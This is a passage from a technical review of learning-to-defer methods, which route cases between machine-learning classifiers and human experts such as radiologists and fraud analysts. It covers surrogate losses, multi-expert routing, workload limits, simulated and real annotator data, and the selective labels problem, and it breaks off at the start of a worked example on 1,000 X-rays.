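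The standard recipe is easy to apply to predicting whether the expert will be right. The hospital sets aside cases with known outcomes and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to what happened. If the system estimated a 90% chance that the expert would be right, the score is 0.1 when the expert was right and 0.9 when the expert was wrong. To get sets that contain the truth at least 85% of the time, the hospital sets the cutoff at the score that about 85% of these cases don't exceed. On a new case, the set includes "right", "wrong" or both, depending on which answers have a score no higher than the cutoff.

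When the set contains both answers, the hospital knows the case is ambiguous. The system might then refuse to decide, or consult both the model and the expert and accept an answer only if they agree. Fang and Nalisnick report that using the rejector's uncertainty led to safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech. Their earlier version, built on the one-versus-all loss, improved on the usual rejector in tests of abstention and consensus on CIFAR-10. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction to defer without training a rejector, which avoids retraining when the experts change.

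The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not remove the selection problem. For the radiologist whose chance of being right is always 80%, but whose estimates come out at 70% or 90%, the recipe gives a cutoff of 0.7. Where the estimate is 70%, the set contains both answers and can't be wrong. Where the estimate is 90%, the set contains only "right" and is correct 80% of the time. The average is 90%, above the guaranteed 85%, but the sets fall short on the images that the system would confidently defer. A hospital that wants the guarantee to hold for deferred cases has to calibrate on those cases.

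### Switching policies when the inputs change

The conformal guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones set aside for calibration. This may not hold in fraud detection, for instance, because criminals change their methods. The estimates for the model and the human analysts then both extrapolate beyond the data, so comparing them may mean little.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that no single deferral policy suits such conditions. Their systems estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data rather than randomness in the outcome, and use it to choose between policies. For example, a bank might compare the two estimates on familiar transactions and send unfamiliar ones to an analyst by default.

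Pearson and colleagues present two methods of this kind, which also handle unequal costs, scarce human decisions and limits on the analysts' time. In tests on fraud detection, both outperformed the best existing methods and improved calibration. In a thesis also titled *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) had studied conformal models and generative models, which learn what typical inputs look like.

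Detecting that a case is unfamiliar shows that the estimates are unreliable, but it doesn't show who should decide the case. A new kind of fraud may be as unfamiliar to the analyst as to the model, so sending it to the analyst by default relies on an assumption about human accuracy that can't be tested with the old records.

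## Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the rejector has to decide whether to defer and to whom, but the optimal rule barely changes. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − max_k P(y = k | x). Deferring to expert j, who makes decision m_j and charges a fee β_j, has an expected cost of 1 − P(m_j = y | x) + β_j. The system picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the classifier is 80% sure of its answer on an X-ray. A trainee would be right 78% of the time for no fee, a general radiologist 85% for a fee of 0.02, and a chest specialist 93% for a fee of 0.08. The expected costs are 0.20 for the classifier, 0.22 for the trainee, 0.17 for the general radiologist and 0.15 for the specialist, so the specialist gets the image. If the specialist's fee rose to 0.12, the general radiologist would get it.

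Under this rule, adding an expert can never do harm, because the system can ignore them, but extra experts can do a lot of harm during training.

### Extending the two standard losses

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, give each of the J experts a deferral score, so the model has K + J scores instead of K + 1. Their softmax loss adds one term for every expert who was right:

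L = −log s_y − Σ_j 1[m_j = y] · log s_⊥j

Their one-versus-all loss instead adds a separate yes-or-no question for each expert, "will expert j be right?". They prove that both losses are consistent.

At the minimum of the softmax loss, every share has the same denominator:

s_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + S) and s_⊥j = P(m_j = y | x) / (1 + S)

where S is the sum of all the experts' probabilities of being right. Solving for one expert's probability gives s_⊥j divided by 1 minus the total share of all the experts. The estimate can exceed 1, as it can with a single expert, and now a mistake about one expert also spoils the estimates for the others. Take 20 experts who are each right 90% of the time. If the network gives one of them a share that is 0.01 too high, at the expense of the labels, the estimates for the other 19 rise from 90% to 111%.

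Verma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three became more accurate, the softmax system's calibration error for the guesser grew almost in step. The one-versus-all system stayed well calibrated for the guesser throughout. In tests on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, they enlarged the pool from 2 to 10 simulated experts, each more accurate than the last. The one-versus-all system was always at least as accurate as a classifier working alone, but the softmax system was sometimes less accurate on the lesions and galaxies.

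The cost-based family of Mao and colleagues extends in the same way:

L = ℓ(g, y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(g, ⊥_j)

Each expert now has their own cost, for instance c_j = α_j · 1[m_j ≠ y] + β_j, where α_j sets how serious that expert's mistakes are and β_j is the fee for consulting them. When β_j = 0, α_j = 1 and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the surrogate loss is the softmax loss above. The regret bound weakens as the number of experts grows. To guarantee that a system with 20 experts is within one percentage point of the optimum, the surrogate regret has to be about 110 times smaller than with one expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* cites a tighter bound that reduces this factor to about 10.

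### Guarantees for joint and two-stage routing

These losses can miss an error-free solution, just like their single-expert versions. In 2025, Mao and colleagues proposed a family for joint training that avoids this. If R experts are right on a case and there are no fees, the loss is

L = (1 − R) · Ψ(s_y) + Σ_{j right} Ψ(s_y + s_⊥j)

With one expert, this is the family L_Ψ described earlier. With two experts who are both right, the first term has a weight of −1. If Ψ were the negative logarithm, the loss would then fall without limit as the true label's share approached zero, so training would push the true label down. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore requires a Ψ that stays bounded, which excludes the logarithm. The choice Ψ(t) = 1 − t gives

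L = 1 − s_y − Σ_{j right} s_⊥j

This loss is one minus the combined share of the options that would have been right. Mao and colleagues prove that it is both consistent and realizable-consistent.

Mao and colleagues' earlier losses for two-stage training, in which the finished classifier counts as one more expert, were consistent. But they were realizable-consistent only when the costs were constants, which excludes costs based on errors. Their 2025 losses remove that restriction for a choice between two experts, such as one classifier and one human, but need further assumptions for larger pools.

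### Why adding experts can hurt

If the 20 experts are each right 90% of the time and the classifier's best label has a probability of 0.95, the system should answer by itself. But the divisor 1 + S is now 19, so the softmax loss trains the network toward a share of 0.050 for the label and 0.047 for each expert. The label's lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to about a quarter of a point, which a network trained on finite data can easily get wrong. With only one such expert, the shares would be 0.500 and 0.474.

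The experts also dominate the training signal. An average case here contributes 18 terms about experts and one about the label. Twenty copies of the same radiologist would have the same effect, even though the extra copies add no knowledge.

*When More Experts Hurt* shows the damage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each simulated expert was 85% accurate on five dog breeds, 75% accurate on other breeds, and guessed on everything else. As the pool grew from 4 to 20 experts, the softmax system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, and the one-versus-all system's rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. The systems classified more than 80% of the images themselves, so most of the added errors were the classifier's own. Going from two experts to eight also raised the softmax system's error rate on two image collections with answers from real people, from 15.2% to 16.7% on one and from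 1.3% to 3.4% on the other.

The one-versus-all loss suffered most, which is odd given how well it did for Verma and colleagues. One difference is that their tasks had at most ten classes, and one-versus-all classifiers tend to struggle with many classes. But that doesn't explain why the error grew as experts were added. The divisor doesn't explain it either, because each one-versus-all score has its own target. A more likely cause is that the scores share one network, and each new expert adds another full-sized loss that competes with the labels for that network.

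PiCCE, the remedy in *When More Experts Hurt*, rewards only one expert per case, the one the model currently scores highest among those who were right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2. With 20 dog specialists, the error rates fell to 41.3% for the softmax version and 42.3% for one-versus-all. The loss is consistent if the best expert is also the one who would add most to any group of the others.

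But PiCCE can fail to choose a specialist who is more accurate than a generalist. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* describes a test in which, on 15% of cases, a specialist is right 75% of the time and a generalist 60%. Both are right on 55% of these cases, only the specialist on 20% and only the generalist on 5%. In five training runs, PiCCE never chose the specialist.

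The condition for consistency holds in this example, so the failure comes from training. If the model ranks the generalist first, the generalist gets credit for 60% of the cases and the specialist only for the 20% that it gets right and the generalist gets wrong, which reinforces the ranking. If the model ranks the specialist first, the specialist gets credit for 75% and the generalist for 5%, which reinforces the opposite ranking. The second ranking has the lower loss, but a network that starts near the first can't leave it by small steps.

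### Separate outputs for labels and experts

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* proposes to stop the labels and experts from competing for shares at all. Its decoupled loss is

L = −log p_y + (λ / J) · Σ_j B_j

Here p_y is the probability that a softmax over the labels alone gives the true label, and B_j is the cross-entropy of a separate yes-or-no output that predicts whether expert j is right. Dividing by J keeps the experts' total weight at λ however many there are. At the minimum, every output equals the actual probability it estimates, so a hospital can subtract each expert's fee after training. With one expert, this is close to the first step of the threshold correction by Narasimhan and colleagues.

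The researchers tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right 70% of the time, and each additional one was a percentage point less accurate. The others knew nothing that the best expert didn't, so adding them should have made no difference.

| Loss | Accuracy, 8 experts | Accuracy, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96% |
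| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 100% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 80% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 64% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 48% |
| Softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% | 31% |
| Mean absolute error | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0% |

Every older loss did worse than having no experts. The mean-absolute-error loss has the best guarantees but came last, because the model trained with it deferred every image and never learned to classify. These experts were of little use, so the test is better evidence of how much harm a loss can do than of how much a team can gain.

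CIFAR-10H adds labels from online workers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In one set of runs on it with 20 experts, the asymmetric softmax, which has no shared divisor, deferred on 99.8% of the images. Its classifier's accuracy fell to 47% on average and varied greatly between runs. The ordinary softmax loss deferred on about 82% of the images and the decoupled loss on 47%. The whole systems were still 94.9%, 95.1% and 96.1% accurate, respectively, because the workers were more accurate than the classifier anyway, so the main drawback of deferring on nearly every image was the extra human labour.

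The collapse also didn't recur reliably. When the researchers repeated the training from three random starting points on one fixed draw of the human answers, both softmax classifiers stayed at about 89%. Different workers filled each "expert" slot on different images, so the test couldn't show whether a system learns which expert is good at what.

The decoupled loss also has a drawback, because the experts' mistakes don't directly affect the classifier's scores. Training therefore does little to make the classifier specialise in the cases that the experts get wrong. In the earlier example with two rules, training would select Rule 1, even though the other rule would make a better team. In predicting forest types with five other models as experts, the classifier reached 94.1% accuracy but the whole system reached only 93.4%, so deferring lowered accuracy.

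No choice of loss removes the winner's curse either, and the problem gets worse with more experts. In the earlier example, one radiologist's accuracy was estimated at either 70% or 90% at random, so the system wrongly deferred half the images. With five such radiologists whose estimates err independently, at least one has an estimated accuracy of 90% on 97% of the images, and the system's accuracy falls from 82.5% to about 80.2%.

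### Asking several experts at once

A hospital can also ask the k most promising experts and take a majority vote. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, by Montreuil and colleagues (2025), extends two-stage training to this case.

Whether a majority vote helps depends on how the experts' accuracies compare and how often they err on the same cases, both of which the single-expert rule can ignore. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This gain justifies the two extra consultations if the cost of each is equivalent to less than 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. If all three always err on the same images, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert. If three experts err independently and are right 95%, 65% and 65% of the time,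 the majority is right about 85% of the time.

The best k therefore varies from case to case. Verma and colleagues vary it using conformal prediction, which builds a set of experts that should include the best one at least 90% of the time. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, some of whom were perfect on a given class. When only one or two were perfect, the variable set reached around 90% accuracy, while a vote of the five top-ranked experts stayed below 80%. With three or more perfect experts, the two methods tied, because three form a majority of five. The method needed an adjustment to keep the sets small, because several experts are often right at once, which makes the best one hard to identify.

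### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information they get. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees the advice. The optimal rule picks the pair with the lowest total of expected error, a penalty for consulting the expert and a penalty for getting the advice. Suppose one radiologist errs on 20% of cases like this one, or on 8% with the patient's full history, and another errs on 12% either way. If fetching the history adds a penalty of 0.03 and consulting either radiologist adds none, the best choice is the first radiologist with the history, with a total of 0.11 against 0.12 for the second, although the second makes fewer errors when neither has the history.

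Multiplying one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice can give the wrong answer. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. But with exponential losses, the router compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks expert 2. Expert 1 scores worse because its score includes the 0.90 penalty for using advice, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

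Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate option is consistent, but it wastes data when each training record includes only some of the sources. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one expert without advice, whose answer is on every record, as a reference. They estimate each pair's error separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the reference errs on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. This method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried, both on a fact-checking task and on a task of buying sensitive data.

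The method assumes that any expert can answer the same case again with different information. A model can easily do this, but a radiologist who has already read an image without the patient's history can't read it afresh.

### Experts who were not in the training data

All the trained systems above have an output for each expert, so a new radiologist has no output until somebody retrains the system. One solution is to train on many experts and give the rejector a small sample of each one's past answers. The rejector can then use a similar sample to decide when to defer to a new expert. Bary and colleagues describe two such methods. L2D-Pop, by Tailor and colleagues (2024), learns to infer a deferral policy from the sample. EA-L2D, by Strong and colleagues (2025), builds an explicit Bayesian description of each expert's performance. Both still need substantial initial training, and they need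 full retraining if the classifier changes.

A small sample alone gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. With 20 past answers from someone who is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 points. A Bayesian estimate accounts for this by starting from the accuracy of a typical expert. If the typical expert is right 80% of the time and that starting estimate is given the weight of ten cases, a newcomer who gets the first five cases right has an estimated accuracy of 87%, not 100%.

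Bary and colleagues' method needs no trained rejector. It uses conformal prediction to turn the classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. If the set has one label, the system answers. If it has several, the system considers only the past answers where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, and picks the expert who was right most often on those answers. If the set contains "cat" and "dog", for example, the system picks someone who tells cats from dogs well over someone with a better overall record. Adding an expert requires only a table of their past answers.

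On CIFAR-10H, the best version was 99.57% accurate, compared with 92.39% for the classifier alone and 98.95% for giving each image to the most accurate person who had labelled it. It also cut the average number of images per person consulted from 49 to 4, mostly by spreading the work over more people. About 5,600 of the 9,000 test images still went to a human.

These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Bary and colleagues report the setting that gave the highest accuracy, and they assumed about 20 past answers per person for every label. With around 15 or fewer, the method was less accurate than the most accurate person. The score also ignores answers outside the set, so someone who calls 30% of cats and dogs "deer" and gets the rest right would have a perfect score. The method also assumes that each person is equally accurate on all images of a class, so it can't learn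 that a radiologist struggles with blurred ones.

A system can also keep learning during use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with the CIFAR-10H workers combined into three groups that each know four of the ten classes. The online method consulted much more accurate groups than a baseline that picked a group at random whenever the classifier was less than 50% confident. This baseline is easy to beat because it learns nothing about the groups.

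### Limits on each expert's workload

If everyone's best choice is the chest specialist, the specialist will soon have too many images. Suppose that radiologists A and B can each take one of the following three:

| Image | Model right | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 82% |

A system that assigns the images in order gives the first to A, the second to B and the third to the model, and gets 2.40 right answers on average. Giving the first to B and the second to A raises this to 2.60, because A is better than B on both images but only slightly better on the first.

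In general, the system assigns each case to one decider so as to maximize the expected number of right answers without exceeding anyone's limit. This amounts to subtracting a separate penalty from each expert's estimated chance of being right. In this example, penalties of 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B let the ordinary rule find the best assignment one image at a time. A minimum coverage works like an equal penalty on every expert. If the model had to answer at least two of the three images, a common penalty of 0.32 would mean that only the first was deferred, to A. When both kinds of limit apply, the two penalties are added together. If a contract guarantees an expert a minimum number of cases, that expert's penalty can become a bonus.

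In practice, errors also differ in cost, since a bank loses a different amount by blocking an honest customer's payment than by letting a fraud through. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, by Alves and colleagues (2024), combines these costs with a workload limit for each expert and tests the assignments on simulated fraud analysts. According to Bary and colleagues, it also tries to relax the usual requirement that every expert label the whole training set. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) instead build the workload limits into training. Limits applied only when cases are assigned are easier to change when an expert goes on leave, because the estimates of which expert is right on which case stay valid and only the assignments have to be recomputed.

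## Where data on human errors comes from

The standard losses require an expert's decision on every training case, because the term 1[m = y] cannot be computed without it. With several experts, most methods require a decision from each one.

Having experts label every case is a lot of work. CheXpert, a public dataset used by Mozannar and Sontag, has about 224,000 chest X-rays. At one minute per image, a radiologist would need about two working years to read them all. If each of ten radiologists did so, the total would be about twenty working years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop whose fraud analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of purchases. The shop can't expect them to review the other 95% just to train a rejector. If all the analysts in a team of ten reviewed the same cases, the team would get through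 only a tenth as many as if they divided the cases among themselves.

### Filling in the missing decisions

When an expert has decided only a few cases, researchers can train a model on those cases to predict whether the expert would be right on the others, then use the predictions as if they were real records. Mozannar and Sontag tried this in 2020 on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's answers for each image. They used human answers for 5,000 images and had only the true labels for another 50,000.

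The resulting system was right on 96.29% of new images, compared with 95.09% for the separate method of comparing two confidences. The human alone scored 95.22%, so the separate method saved labour but was no more accurate than the human. Mozannar and Sontag trained a third version on the 50,000 images without any expert and then fine-tuned it on the 5,000. It reached 96.03%, so the imputed decisions added only about a quarter of a percentage point.

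Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, make better use of the cases without an expert decision. They first train a network on the true labels so that it places similar images close together. A second model uses this arrangement and a few expert answers to learn where the expert tends to be right. Its training is semi-supervised, so it also learns from images the expert never saw. It then generates artificial expert decisions for the rest of the training set, which any ordinary deferral method can use. They tested this on photographs in 100 classes with simulated experts, and on chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings. With only a few expert answers per class, the human-AI team outperformed either alone.

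*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) extends the idea to experts who join later. Its system summarises each expert as a list of numbers computed from a few past answers. It uses this summary to generate artificial decisions for training and to adapt to a new expert during use. On three datasets, the system quickly approached an oracle's performance.

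However, artificial decisions contain no information about the expert beyond what is in the original answers. If the few recorded cases don't show a radiologist's weakness, the rejector won't learn about it.

Imputation is also unreliable when the recorded cases are not a random sample. Fraud analysts review the purchases that the classifier scores as uncertain, so a model of their errors has to extrapolate to ordinary purchases. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a company can't use learning to defer to improve a deferral system it already runs, or even to update one from its own records. Past decisions can also cause outcomes to be missing, as the next section explains.

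### Choosing which decisions to collect

When an expert has time to answer only a few hundred questions, it makes sense to choose them carefully. A radiologist might, for example, read every image correctly up to some level of blur and misread everything blurrier. If blur runs from 0 to 1, a researcher could ask about an image at 0.5, then one in the middle of the range that still contains the limit, and so on. Ten questions would locate the limit to within 0.001. With images picked at random, it would take roughly a thousand.

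The algorithm by Charusaie and colleagues generalises this. It keeps every description of the expert's errors that fits the answers so far, and asks the expert only about cases on which these descriptions disagree. It then uses one of the remaining descriptions to predict the expert's errors on the other cases, and trains the classifier and rejector on the result. The number of expert answers needed grows like log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable deferral loss. If the cases are picked at random, their analysis gives log(1/ε)/ε². Reducing the loss from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about 1.5 times as many answers when the algorithm chooses the cases, but 150 times as many when they are random.

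The guarantee rests on two very strong assumptions, that some classifier and rejector together make no errors and that the expert's mistakes are exactly predictable from x. These assumptions account for part of the advantage, because with such a predictable expert even choosing questions at random would require only about 1/ε answers. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time on some kind of image breaks the second assumption, and a single careless slip could make the algorithm permanently discard the correct description. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm only on artificial data with a simulated expert, where it did need fewer answers.

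With several experts, the system can also save effort by not asking all of them. For each training case, the algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* picks one expert at random and asks them with a probability that depends on how much the routing rules still under consideration differ on that expert. To keep the estimated loss correct on average, it weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being collected. With four experts and a 50% chance of asking the chosen one, that chance is one in eight, so the answer counts eight times.

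The standard method needs every expert's answer on every case. If a perfect routing rule exists, the number of answers the new algorithm needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, or only logarithmically according to a sharper analysis. On ten public datasets, it reached similar accuracy with 35–40% of the usual number of answers when there were two classes, and under 30% when there were more.

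Most of that saving comes from never asking more than one expert per case, rather than from choosing which cases to skip. The tests had one simulated expert for each class, so with two classes this rule alone halves the number of answers. A figure of 35–40% then means that the algorithm skipped only 20–30% of the cases.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a system that learns during use. It receives feedback only on whether the expert it consulted was right, so it has to make some of its choices at random to learn about the others. In a hospital, this would mean sending some patients to a clinician who did not look like the best choice.

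### Simulated experts

Many researchers simulate the expert to avoid the cost of collecting human decisions. Simulated experts make experiments repeatable, but they can also make the rejector's task much easier than it would be with a person.

The most common simulated expert is perfect on some classes and guesses at random on the rest. With ten classes, its accuracy is 100% on the classes it knows and 10% on the others, so the rejector only has to recognise the class, which the classifier is already learning to do. By contrast, the average person in CIFAR-10H correctly labels 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

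Another, less obvious problem is that the program simulating the expert starts from the true label. On the favoured classes, its answers are therefore correct even when the photograph is too blurred for anyone to read. A rejector trained on these answers can learn that unreadable images are safe to defer, even though a person could not read them either.

Mozannar and Sontag used a variation on this in their CheXpert experiment. Their simulated radiologist was more accurate when the X-ray showed a support device. They reasoned that patients with these devices have a medical history the radiologist might know. Their method outperformed the alternatives, and its lead grew as they widened the gap between the radiologist's accuracy with and without a device. But the rejector could succeed by learning to detect the device.

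A second approach uses another trained model as the expert, often with a few extra facts about each case, as Madras and colleagues did. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) object in *FiFAR* that if both models use the same algorithm and mostly the same inputs, they will agree more than a human and a model would. A fixed model also always gives the same answer to the same input, so with enough data a rejector can learn exactly where the model errs, which it could not do with an inconsistent person.

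The third approach makes the chance of error depend on the details of the case. FiFAR applies it to a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, generated from anonymised real ones. Its 50 artificial fraud analysts err with probabilities

P(false alarm) = σ(β_0 − α · s) and P(missed fraud) = σ(β_1 + α · s)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and s is a weighted sum of the application's features and a fraud model's score. The weights differ between analysts. The parameters β_0 and β_1 set their basic error rates, and α sets how strongly the errors depend on the case. With β_0 = β_1 = −1 and α = 1, an analyst raises false alarms on 27% of honest applications and misses 27% of frauds when s = 0. When s = 1, the analyst raises false alarms on 12% of honest applications but misses half of the frauds.

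FiFAR's analysts fall into four groups. Standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve features on average. "Sparse" analysts use fewer features, "model-agreeing" ones rely heavily on the score, and "unfair" ones are more likely to reject honest older customers. FiFAR also limits how many cases each analyst can take and provides a training set with only one analyst's decision per case, as a real team might.

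Alves and colleagues compared two ways of assigning the doubtful applications to analysts. One assigns them at random, and the other predicts each analyst's errors and finds the best assignment for the whole batch. The table shows the weighted total of errors across four settings, with one missed fraud counting as much as about 19 false alarms. The fraud model alone had a weighted total of 918.

| Team | Random assignment | Predicted errors |
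|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Sparse | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Model-agreeing | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Unfair | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Predicting errors helped only with the three simpler kinds of analyst. With the standard analysts, probably the closest to real people, it did worse than random assignment. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few frauds for good estimates.

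A later system from the same company, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), did better. It also trains on one decision per case. It uses one model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so one analyst's mistakes can improve the estimates for the others. In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

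Even these simulated analysts' errors are easier to learn than those of real people. Each recorded feature pushes their errors in only one direction, and the weights never change. A real analyst might distrust an address only because of a fraud there last week.

Simulation is still common. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) introduces another synthetic benchmark, in which artificial users accept or override an AI's recommendations. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (NeurIPS 2026) used four standard datasets, of which only CIFAR-10H contains recorded answers from a crowd.

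### Data sets with real annotators

To train and test a system with several real experts, researchers need many answers from each expert, a record of who gave which answer, and every expert's answer on every test case. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets suitable for training such a system.

- A set of 4,374 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health has readings by 22 experts. A separate panel of three radiologists supplied the true labels.
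- A set of 1,471 tweets has labels for hate speech and offensive language from 170 online workers. About ten workers labelled each tweet, so each worker labelled 87 on average.

Eighty-seven answers split equally among four kinds of tweet leave only about 22 per kind, so the rejector can hardly distinguish a worker's strengths from luck.

CIFAR-10H has far more answers, but telling a cat from a horse takes no special training. Mozannar and Sontag also picked each answer at random from the crowd's answers, so their "expert" did not have any one person's weaknesses. Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape, also has many answers per image. But nobody can check a galaxy up close, so researchers often use the volunteers' votes as the true label too.

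### Tests on clinical records

Hospitals hold records of many human decisions, often with later evidence of whether they were right. In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues used such records to test CoDoC, a system developed at Google. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It learns the range of scores in which clinicians do better than the AI, and defers to clinicians on cases in that range.

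On British breast-screening records, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% when combined with three of five commercial AI systems.

These results are retrospective, as are those of Raghu and colleagues on retinal photographs and of Mozannar and colleagues on X-rays. Whenever the system defers an old case, the researchers look up the clinician's recorded decision. They have to assume that the clinician would have decided the same way if the system had deferred the case to them.

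Simpler ways of dividing the work have been tested in live use. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support, where the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. In 2023 they reported that radiologists found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, and that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. This is strong evidence that an AI can usefully direct radiologists' attention. But the trial did not test learning to defer, because a radiologist still decided every case and the AI applied a fixed threshold instead of learning where the radiologists err.

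### When the true label is an expert's opinion

When the "true" label is only what some experts thought, an expert who helped to set it looks better than they are.

If three people each label a yes-or-no case correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and their majority vote counts as the truth, each of them will agree with the vote 84% of the time. A fourth person with the same accuracy and independent errors would agree with it only 74% of the time. A classifier that is correct 85% of the time would agree with it 78% of the time, if its errors are also independent. The rejector would therefore defer to a member of the panel, although the classifier is 5 percentage points more accurate.

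The hate-speech collection in which three people's votes set each label has this problem. So do the CheXpert training labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists who wrote those reports were used as the experts, they would seem to be right almost every time. A separate panel, as in the X-ray set with 22 readers, removes this advantage but not the mistakes that the panel and the readers share.

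*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies the extreme in which the experts who receive the deferred cases also supply all the training labels. A company partly automating its hiring might do this because no outside dataset fits its jobs. The system treats the combined decision on each applicant as correct and gives more weight to the experts who agreed with it.

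Any bias that most of the experts share then becomes part of the data treated as true. Suppose that three quarters of the experts are always right about one group of applicants and guess on a second group, while the remaining quarter do the reverse. If the system starts by choosing experts at random, its decisions are right for 87.5% of the first group and 62.5% of the second. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on these decisions doesn't narrow the gap.

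One remedy is to start with some outside information about which expert suits which case. For example, a moderator who writes in the dialect of a post may judge it better. In one test, each of two simulated experts was always right on one group of cases and right 20% of the time on the other. Starting with equal weights gave 60% accuracy, while starting with 0.6 on the suitable expert and 0.4 on the other gave 92%, so even weak information can be enough.

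A second test, on about 25,000 tweets with 40 simulated moderators, gave a smaller gain. Identifying two suitable moderators for each dialect raised accuracy from 79% to 82% and narrowed the gap between the dialects from 21 points to 16. The system was less accurate on tweets in standard English, even though 30 of the 40 moderators were better at those, so the moderators' bias can't fully explain the gap.

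Keswani and colleagues also prove that training can discover a perfect expert who was not identified by the starting information, provided that accurate experts together begin with more than half of the weight and the system consults the overlooked expert often enough. If the starting information leads the system to give most of the weight to inaccurate experts, the guarantee no longer applies, and a closed pipeline has no independent labels to reveal the mistake.

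## Evaluating deferral when some outcomes are never seen

A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses this example to illustrate selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for cases handled in a certain way. Banks have the same problem because only people who receive a loan can repay it or default. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson point out that doctors have it too, because a patient they don't test has no test result.

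The gaps do harm mainly because they usually don't fall at random. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 of them, and 6 of those (10%) fail to return. The judge jails the other 40 partly because of how they behaved in the courtroom, and 12 of those (30%) would have failed to return. The true rate for the whole group is 18%. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate it at 10%, and a test on released defendants would make the model look perfectly calibrated.

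### Missing outcomes and missing decisions

Data from a deferral system can be missing the true outcome y, as in the bail example. They can also be missing the decision of whichever party did not handle the case. If an AI reports an X-ray as normal without deferring, the data will not include a radiologist's reading of it, even if a later scan reveals the true diagnosis.

Missing outcomes limit evaluation more than missing decisions do. The deferral loss of the current system depends only on the true outcomes and the answers of whoever decided each case, the model or the expert. A hospital that doesn't know what the other would have answered can still work out how often its system is wrong, but not whether a different threshold, or no deferral at all, would have been better. If outcomes are missing, it can't calculate either of these.

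The two gaps can occur together. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the true label arrives only for cases the system defers, and only after the expert has worked through the queue. The system therefore never receives the labels needed to check its own answers.

### Why the obvious comparison fails

A hospital that knows the true outcomes can easily calculate the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred images and the model's accuracy on the images it kept, but comparing the two is misleading. Suppose the full facts about 1,000 X-rays are as follows.

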